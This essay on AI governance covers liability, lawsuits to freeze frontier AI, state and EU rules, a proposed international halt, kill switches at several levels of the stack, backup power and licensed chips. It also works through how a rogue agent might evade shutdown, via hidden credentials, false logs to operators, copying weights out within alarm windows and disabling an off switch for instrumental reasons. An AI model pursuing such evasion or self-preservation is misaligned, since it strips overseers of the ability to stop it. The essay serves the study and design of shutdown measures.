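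Companies might also find ways to prevent the minor incidents without making a disaster less likely. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid government websites without fixing whatever made them ignore their limits. Weil conceded this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and argued that courts should set the highest damages for harms whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk. That is sensible, but courts would also have to estimate how much preventing each harm reduces that risk. Very large penalties would also tempt companies to hide minor incidents, so the plan works much better alongside a duty to report them.

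In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil named two problems that liability can't handle well. Some disasters may come without any earlier, smaller incident, so courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. A careful company that advances the field may also push its rivals to hurry, but no court could sensibly hold it responsible for what they then do. Liability can therefore make racing more expensive without charging developers for the pressure they put on one another, and that pressure is the main concern of the collective rules view.

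Weil still thinks liability should come first. The legal writers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the basic problem of developers imposing risks on other people. By February 2026, according to Harvard College's (2026) account of a talk by Weil, the framework also included strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In Noema, Weil compared frontier AI to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. Insurance would put pressure on developers before an accident, but only for losses that insurers can cover.

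Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A regulator with imperfect information sets some standards too low, and liability gives firms a reason to go beyond them. Firms that couldn't pay for a disaster, or might escape a lawsuit, still have to meet the standard. The case for regulation is therefore strongest for the largest AI risks, while liability can do more about break-ins, data theft and other harms where the victim has someone to sue.

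### Lawsuits that try to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on a California law against unfair business practices, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money but not damages. It therefore has little in common with Weil's plan and would instead have a judge do the work of a regulator.

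They allege that five practices are unlawful, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing agents that break into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its own developer may be unable to contain

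The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because California already has a law against breaking into computers, though legislators wrote it for people who do so knowingly. No statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs' case against that relies more on the old idea of public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community. They must also show a loss of their own, and they say they diverted staff and money from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

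Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance. This is persuasive because executives who call their product a threat to humanity have little ground to object when they are quoted. But it could also discourage companies from speaking openly about risks, since a developer that expects its risk assessments to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to write fewer or vaguer ones unless the law requires them.

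Judges had not ruled on the suit by mid-November. Even if the plaintiffs win, the order would bind only the defendants, so developers in China and elsewhere could continue their work. But suing five companies together at least avoids holding one back for the benefit of the other four.

Florida sued a single company, OpenAI, in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson then said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause followed both Florida's request and OpenAI's hacking incidents, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit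 had to do with it. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values.

Developers can also face legal trouble for slowing down together. Bot Mutiny mentions a suit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The same companies are also being sued for refusing to stop. Only a legislature can reliably settle this conflict, by specifying which kinds of cooperation on safety are legal.

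### What binding rules now require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and give California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who report dangers.

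SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. A penalty that size is almost certainly too small to outweigh what a developer gains by racing, though bad publicity may matter more.

The Act does make a company's voluntary framework legally binding. But the company may still rewrite it, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise only what they are sure to deliver. Critics of regulation often worry that staff will ask whether a document meets the rules instead of whether the model is safe. SB 53 runs some risk of that, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague framework than a precise and demanding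 one.

A July 2025 press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill's approach as "trust, but verify". The final Act relies more on trust than on verification, because it requires no outside audit. Industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, and it lost safety and liability provisions as a result, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Other governments are watching how California uses the powers left in the Act, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

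New York's legislature similarly first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois now has a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

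The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

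A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

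| Law | State in December 2026 | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No, it requires reports and compliance with the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it requires much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | It can take a model off the European market, but not directly stop training elsewhere |
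| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Only through the developer's own judgement that the risk is unacceptable |

The European rules also show how hard it is to write a law for events nobody has seen yet. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, while agents can do damage during a company's internal tests.

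Companies sometimes threaten to move abroad when a government proposes strict rules. This is a much stronger objection to a national limit on training than to rules about what a company may sell. A company could avoid the training limit by training elsewhere and selling the finished model back, but a developer that leaves Europe still has to obey the AI Act if it wants European customers.

### Who writes the rules?

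Several developers now ask for stronger laws, which leads critics to suspect regulatory capture. In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). SB 53 defines a catastrophe with the same figures, but uses them to set what companies must assess and report.

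Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic agreed to revise its draft AI safety bill after AI safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that people who circulate a bill ask for less than their ideal, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point.

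Large companies may accept rules in principle and then weaken the parts that could stop them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this worry better than the more common one, that they will ask for burdensome rules to keep out small rivals. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they do very little to protect large developers from new competitors. Their weakness is that a large company can comply with them and barely change how fast it develops AI.

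In November Amodei asked for more, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider measures to pace frontier AI development. The speed limits would go well beyond existing American law, because a company could not satisfy them by publishing a document. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. That objection has less force against an agreement that also binds those states.

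### An agreement to halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted such an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

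The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use. The 10²⁴ limit is very low, since training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations.

Inspectors would look for chips because they can't see a training run directly. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16, running at half its peak speed, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, informants and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.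 At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. The coalition would therefore ban work on more capable general AI and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

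A country that broke the rules openly would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt its project by other means. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions over weapons programmes, which suggests that those means could include force. The halt depends on this part of the plan, though it is the least comfortable part.

The plan would let officials track chips, question scientists and forbid research, and a government could turn these powers on its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a handful of people might then control a superintelligent system. This argument holds only if someone could build such a system soon and control it. Anyone who thinks that unlikely has less reason to accept the surveillance that the plan would certainly bring.

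A fixed limit could also come too early, before anyone knows which systems are dangerous, and deprive people of useful medicines and inventions. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and they would let the members change the thresholds. They also see a danger in acting too late, because if a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research already existed, inspectors would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which is far more intrusive. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models increasingly perform its research, so an agreement that controls only training may not remain sufficient for long.

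### How far does the ozone treaty help?

Governments have restricted a profitable technology before. They agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Members can also tighten the schedules as the science improves without negotiating a new treaty, which answers the objection that early rules make early mistakes permanent.

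The Montreal Protocol gave countries good reasons to join. Members banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, allowed poorer countries more time and later paid them to switch. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining something like an assurance game, in which countries do better by joining once enough others have. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no comparable trade restrictions. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* uses it to show that countries can benefit from others' restraint while doing little themselves, and argues that AI rules also need enforcement. An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by refusing advanced chips to countries that stayed out, which Scher and colleagues also propose.

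Companies also had an interest in the ozone treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Its self-interest helped the public in this case, which is a reason to judge a rule by its effects as well as by who asked for it.

But AI differs from CFCs in several ways. Refrigerators worked almost as well with other chemicals, whereas a country that gives up more capable AI has no substitute that offers the same military and economic advantages. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Few governments believe they would gain from limiting AI alone.

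Cheating is also easier to detect when it releases chemicals into the atmosphere than when it happens in a data centre. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would depend on finding the chips. The ozone layer could also survive several years of cheating by a few factories, whereas one successful violation could defeat a halt on AI development if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence.

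### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for more effort to make society harder to damage. They call this societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society, but still think institutions need reform.

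Resilience could mean fixing flaws in old software before attackers find them, keeping hospitals running when their computers fail, or checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work against any AI system, including a foreign one or an open-weight model that nobody can recall. They also largely avoid the collective action problem. A city that protects its water supply is safer even if no other city does the same, so it doesn't need to trust a rival or wait for a treaty.

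Scher and colleagues argue that defence won't always be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including engineered diseases, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get powerful AI before hospitals and power companies have fixed their systems. This second point is difficult for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because organisations that are slow to gain AI's benefits are also slow to build defences, and an AI agent can attack a hospital that has never adopted AI.

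The protection resilience gives therefore depends on how much time there is to build it, and rules that slow frontier development would provide more. A government that doubts it can get such rules has even more reason to start making its hospitals and water systems more resilient now.

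## What would it take to switch off an AI system physically?

A rule requiring a company to stop an AI system is useful only if somebody can carry it out. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous, and an AI kill switch would do a similar job. But a refinery stands in one place and usually has one operator, while *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that people could install switches at many levels of an AI system, from the chips and power supply to the software and network connections. The person or organization that controls the switch at each level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI.

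### Seven places to stop a system

| Where | Who holds the switch | What else stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Staff of the developer or customer | Very little | Other copies of the model |
| Accounts and passwords | Whoever issued them | Legitimate work on the same accounts | The model, and any access nobody knows about |
| The model on all its servers | The developer, if it controls them | Every customer's use of the model | Copies on other people's machines |
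| Network links | Data centre operators and internet companies | Other services on the same links | The model, cut off from the outside |
| Chips | Whoever runs the servers | Other jobs on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| The building | The data centre operator | Every other tenant's computers | Copies in other buildings |
| The grid connection | The utility or grid operator | Perhaps other users on the same line | The data centre, on backup power |

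At most levels, the action can be narrow or broad. A network engineer can block one internet address or thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

Stopping one process is easy, but the software that manages large online services often treats the stop as a fault and starts a replacement within seconds. Staff therefore have to stop that software too.

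An agent also needs passwords and accounts to do much on other computers. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. This method is precise and does little damage to anyone else. But an agent may have stolen or created passwords that its operators don't know about and so can't cancel.

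Switching off a model everywhere affects far more people than stopping one misbehaving agent. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than safeguards are improving. A water company that has built its work around the same model as the misbehaving agent would lose it at the same moment.

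Cutting the network links leaves the model running but unable to communicate with outside systems or people. Unlike cutting the power, this preserves the computer's working memory, which may hold the best record of what the agent did and where it sent copies of itself. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins often isolate a machine before switching it off for the same reason.

Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries as well as the mains. Pressing it in a shared building would also stop other tenants' computers. At a hearing on a Texas data centre bill, an industry representative warned of "significant consequences" from even a momentary interruption and listed governments, police, hospitals and banks among the customers, The Spokesman-Review reported. The industry was arguing against regulation, but its description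 of who uses data centres is accurate.

### Stopping a run and removing a model

Cutting the power stops an AI system from running but doesn't remove the model, because the weights stay on the disk. Any notes the system has saved and any programs it has left on other computers also survive. To remove the model, staff would have to delete the weights from the disk, from backups and from partner companies' computers, and they couldn't be sure they had found every copy.

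Running a copy also takes much less hardware than training the original did. One of Nvidia's H100 chips holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some room for the calculations. Two standard AI servers contain 16 chips and together draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 average American homes. According to figures in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the data centres around Loudoun County, Virginia, draw up to 4,248 megawatts. That is more than 200,000 times what the two servers draw, so an inspector looking for unusual power consumption would have little chance of noticing them there.

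Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings, so it would not prevent someone from running an existing model that can run on 16 or fewer.

In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those that people had already downloaded. A developer that chooses to publish a model's weights is likewise unable to recall the downloaded copies.

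Governments could still make such a model less convenient to use. Hosting sites could drop it, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. Refusal by cloud companies would matter most for the largest models, since few people own servers that can run them. These steps would reduce the number of users but would not stop a determined user.

### Evidence from computer worms

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are the best historical evidence on removing software that has spread. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. It existed only in working memory, so restarting a computer removed it. But restarting individual computers did little to clear the worm from the network, because infected machines elsewhere could soon reinfect any computer whose owner had not also fixed the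 flaw that let the worm in.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers and checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. Researchers worked out the list in advance, and an alliance of companies and internet authorities blocked most of the addresses, which largely kept the worm's makers from using it. But blocking the addresses didn't remove the worm from infected computers, and Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million of them in the last quarter of 2011.

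In May 2017 a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread of the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the worm checked before attacking. The worm's makers had built in this off switch. Altered versions kept circulating, and one halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC more than a year later.

Police had more success with Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. In January 2021 they took over the servers that controlled Emotet and used them to send out an update that removed it. An agent that relies on a model on its developer's servers has a similar weakness, because the developer can stop the model no matter which computers the agent has broken into, but an agent that runs its own copy of the weights is more like Conficker.

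A frontier AI model would be easier to switch off than a computer worm in one respect. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a frontier model is billions of times larger and needs expensive chips whose owners would probably notice someone else using them. In other respects, an AI system would be harder to switch off. Conficker followed fixed rules that researchers could analyse and predict, while a capable agent could change its methods in response to defenders. Plenty of people would also want to keep a useful open-weight model after a government told them to delete it, whereas almost nobody wanted to keep Conficker.

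### The six-step ladder

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere have examined the most literal meaning of unplugging, which is cutting off the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, place it last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
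2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the agent from the network and cancels its credentials. This fails if the agent has credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines it does not control.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, but that would take time.
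5. Authorities compel internet companies to disconnect the facility. This fails if they miss a single route, and the legal powers for it are unsuitable, untested or both.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the grid connection. This fails if backup power keeps the building running or the agent uses computers abroad.

Colgan and colleagues stress that failures of the six steps are connected, since a capable system could deceive the staff who watch it, take over the computers that would carry out the order, and persuade people not to act. If each step failed one time in five, independently of the others, all six would fail only about once in 16,000 incidents. But if one incident in fifty involved a system that could do all this, all six would fail at least once in fifty incidents. Hetzscholdt (2026) sensibly recommends keeping weights, credentials, money, computing power and network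 access under separate controls, so that losing one does not mean losing the rest, although the dates in the title, *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, are guesswork.

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the altered agent or its hardware, so step 3 is unavailable.

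Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access and step 2 fails. It also gives the firm false logs, so step 1 fails too. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders.

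Apart from the false logs, the example relies mostly on ordinary business arrangements. The developer has no off switch because its contract didn't give it one, and a different licence could have kept the model on the developer's own servers. The building's owner could still cut power to the leased equipment if somebody traced the agent there and persuaded the owner to act.

They identify five ways an order to cut the electricity could fail today, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

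### Backup power

Engineers design data centres to keep working when the grid fails, and the backup equipment responds the same way when someone disconnects the power deliberately. NERC's *Incident Review*, from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains that batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a generator to start. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning wheel connected to a diesel engine.

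Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia has had several sudden transfers to backup power. On 10 July 2024, a transmission line fault there caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power. Some had controls that disconnect a data centre from the grid after three disturbances in a minute and keep it disconnected until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

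A larger transfer followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put another line out of service. Data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, the most that PJM, the region's grid operator, has experienced. They were back on the grid within 30 minutes, according to Wharton. But Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports that data centres used backup power for several days after a fire at a Loudoun County substation in 2025.

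These were accidents. An official who wanted to stop the computers could send people to shut off the generators, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to run dry. That might take days, though, and some new AI data centres normally generate much of their own electricity from gas. Cutting off a large cluster suddenly also disturbs the grid. In July 2026 voltage and frequency rose when so much demand disappeared, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

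### Can US officials cut the power?

Grid equipment can disconnect a line in a fraction of a second, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the system might have copied itself elsewhere.

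The federal government has emergency powers over electricity and has used them on data centres. During a snowstorm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators to tell data centres to start their backup generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by July the Energy Department had issued six such authorisations since May for PJM alone. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, described another in October. These orders are meant to save electricity for other users, and the data centres keep computing.

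The statute behind them is also poorly suited to stopping an AI system. It lets the Energy Secretary order companies to connect equipment and to generate or deliver electricity, but it does not mention ordering them to disconnect a customer. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe the authority as designed for wartime and sudden emergencies, and criticise the Trump administration for using it to keep old coal plants open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one of those orders, saying that the Energy Department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent interventions that the statute does not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). An escaped AI system would be a more sudden emergency than an ageing power station, but not an electricity shortage, so officials could not be sure of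 winning in court.

In an obvious catastrophe, officials would probably act first and defend themselves in court later. Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear in a civilisational emergency. Their finding matters more in a smaller incident, where the company denies that anything is wrong and the utility's lawyers worry about being sued. It does not apply when the data centre's operator agrees to switch off, because the operator can turn off its own equipment without an emergency law. New shutdown laws could change the legal position.

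### Chips that need a licence

The licensed chips that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 would avoid several of these difficulties. In a design of this kind, a security circuit on each chip checks a digital licence that only the licensing authority can issue. Each licence lasts for a fixed period, after which the chip stops or slows down sharply unless it receives a new one. The authority only has to decline to renew the licence, so nobody has to enter the building, and backup power makes no difference.

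Choosing how long licences should last is difficult. A rogue system with a 30-day licence could keep running for up to that long after the authority decides to stop it. But if licences last only an hour, a fault at the licensing office could stop AI services around the world within an hour. The authority would also need to know which chips the system was using. Otherwise it would have to stop renewing licences for a whole company or region and accept the disruption.

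Companies have already installed millions of AI chips without such a lock, and enough of them will keep working for years to run copies of today's models. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could keep a rogue system's chips running or switch off somebody else's. Governments might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority could disable, and try to make their own instead, which would leave fewer chips under the authority's control.

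### Options against a system that has spread worldwide

If copies of a rogue AI system were running in many countries, switching off buildings one at a time might be hopeless. In a preliminary 2025 study for RAND, Vermeer examined three drastic responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools for fighting the system.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces a pulse of radio energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific knocked out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away. One explosion affects only the region below it, so shutting down an AI system with servers on every continent would take many. The pulse might not destroy servers inside metal cabinets and shielded buildings, or files on disconnected drives. It could also cripple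 hospitals, water pumps and vehicles, and a country that detected the launch might think it was under nuclear attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common switch. Even a complete shutdown would leave each copy running on its own machines, able to reconnect once service returned. Defenders would lose much of their ability to coordinate, and payments and deliveries of food and medicine would start to fail. A short shutdown might still help if defenders already knew where the copies were and needed to stop them from spreading during removal.

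Specialised tools would do the least harm if they worked. Such a tool might search networks for copies of the rogue system and disable them. The Welchia worm, released in 2003, was a crude precedent. It tried to delete another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's fix for the flaw Blaster had used, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. A modern tool could be far more careful, but it would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and it would need a reliable off switch of its own.

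Governments would struggle to justify the first two options unless the danger was already extreme, and by then the system would have had the most time to prepare. It makes much more sense to stop a system before it has spread.

### When does unplugging work?

Unplugging an AI system works well when the operator knows where it is running, no usable copies exist elsewhere, and the people who control the switch notice the problem early and are willing to act. Most agents running on a developer's own servers probably meet the first two conditions. Whether the system would try to resist is a separate question.

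The time available depends partly on how fast data can leave the building. These are the times needed to send out one terabyte of weights:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |

OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause an agent. At the highest speed, a complete copy could leave within those 30 minutes, even if the alarm sounded immediately. At 1 gigabit per second, staff could use the full 30 minutes and still stop the copy from finishing if the alarm sounded within the first hour and 43 minutes. At the lowest speed, they would have most of a day. Compressing the weights could halve the copying times, though it would somewhat reduce the model's quality, and a thief who carried out a drive would avoid the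 limit on transfer speed.

Developers can make the off switch more useful without changing the power supply. In 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems, partly because weight files are so large that a thief would need a long time to extract them. Developers can also keep a list of every copy of the weights and its location, and practise shutting a model down on all its servers. A drill would show, before an emergency, how long the shutdown takes and which customers have no substitute.

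## Would a capable AI system let itself be switched off?

A shutdown drill shows how quickly staff can stop a model that does not resist. A more capable agent might hide its activity, copy itself to another server or persuade its operators not to switch it off. Some researchers argue that an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever goal its developers gave it. Others have tried to design agents that have no such reason.

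Most of this work is mathematical and describes idealised agents, not any product on sale. An agent in these models "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first when both are available. The word doesn't imply feelings, and none of the arguments depends on a machine fearing death.

### Why most goals favour staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would help an agent achieve most of the goals it could have. Nick Bostrom generalized the point in 2012 with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its present goals.

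A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is then 85.5%. If it can disable the switch first, and the delay lowers its chance of success only to 93%, it does better by disabling the switch.

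Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, mention critics who think a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to protect itself. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee is a counterexample, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. But to resist, it has to know about the switch and be able to disable it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of a system that can do neither, so its goals don't affect whether people can turn it off.

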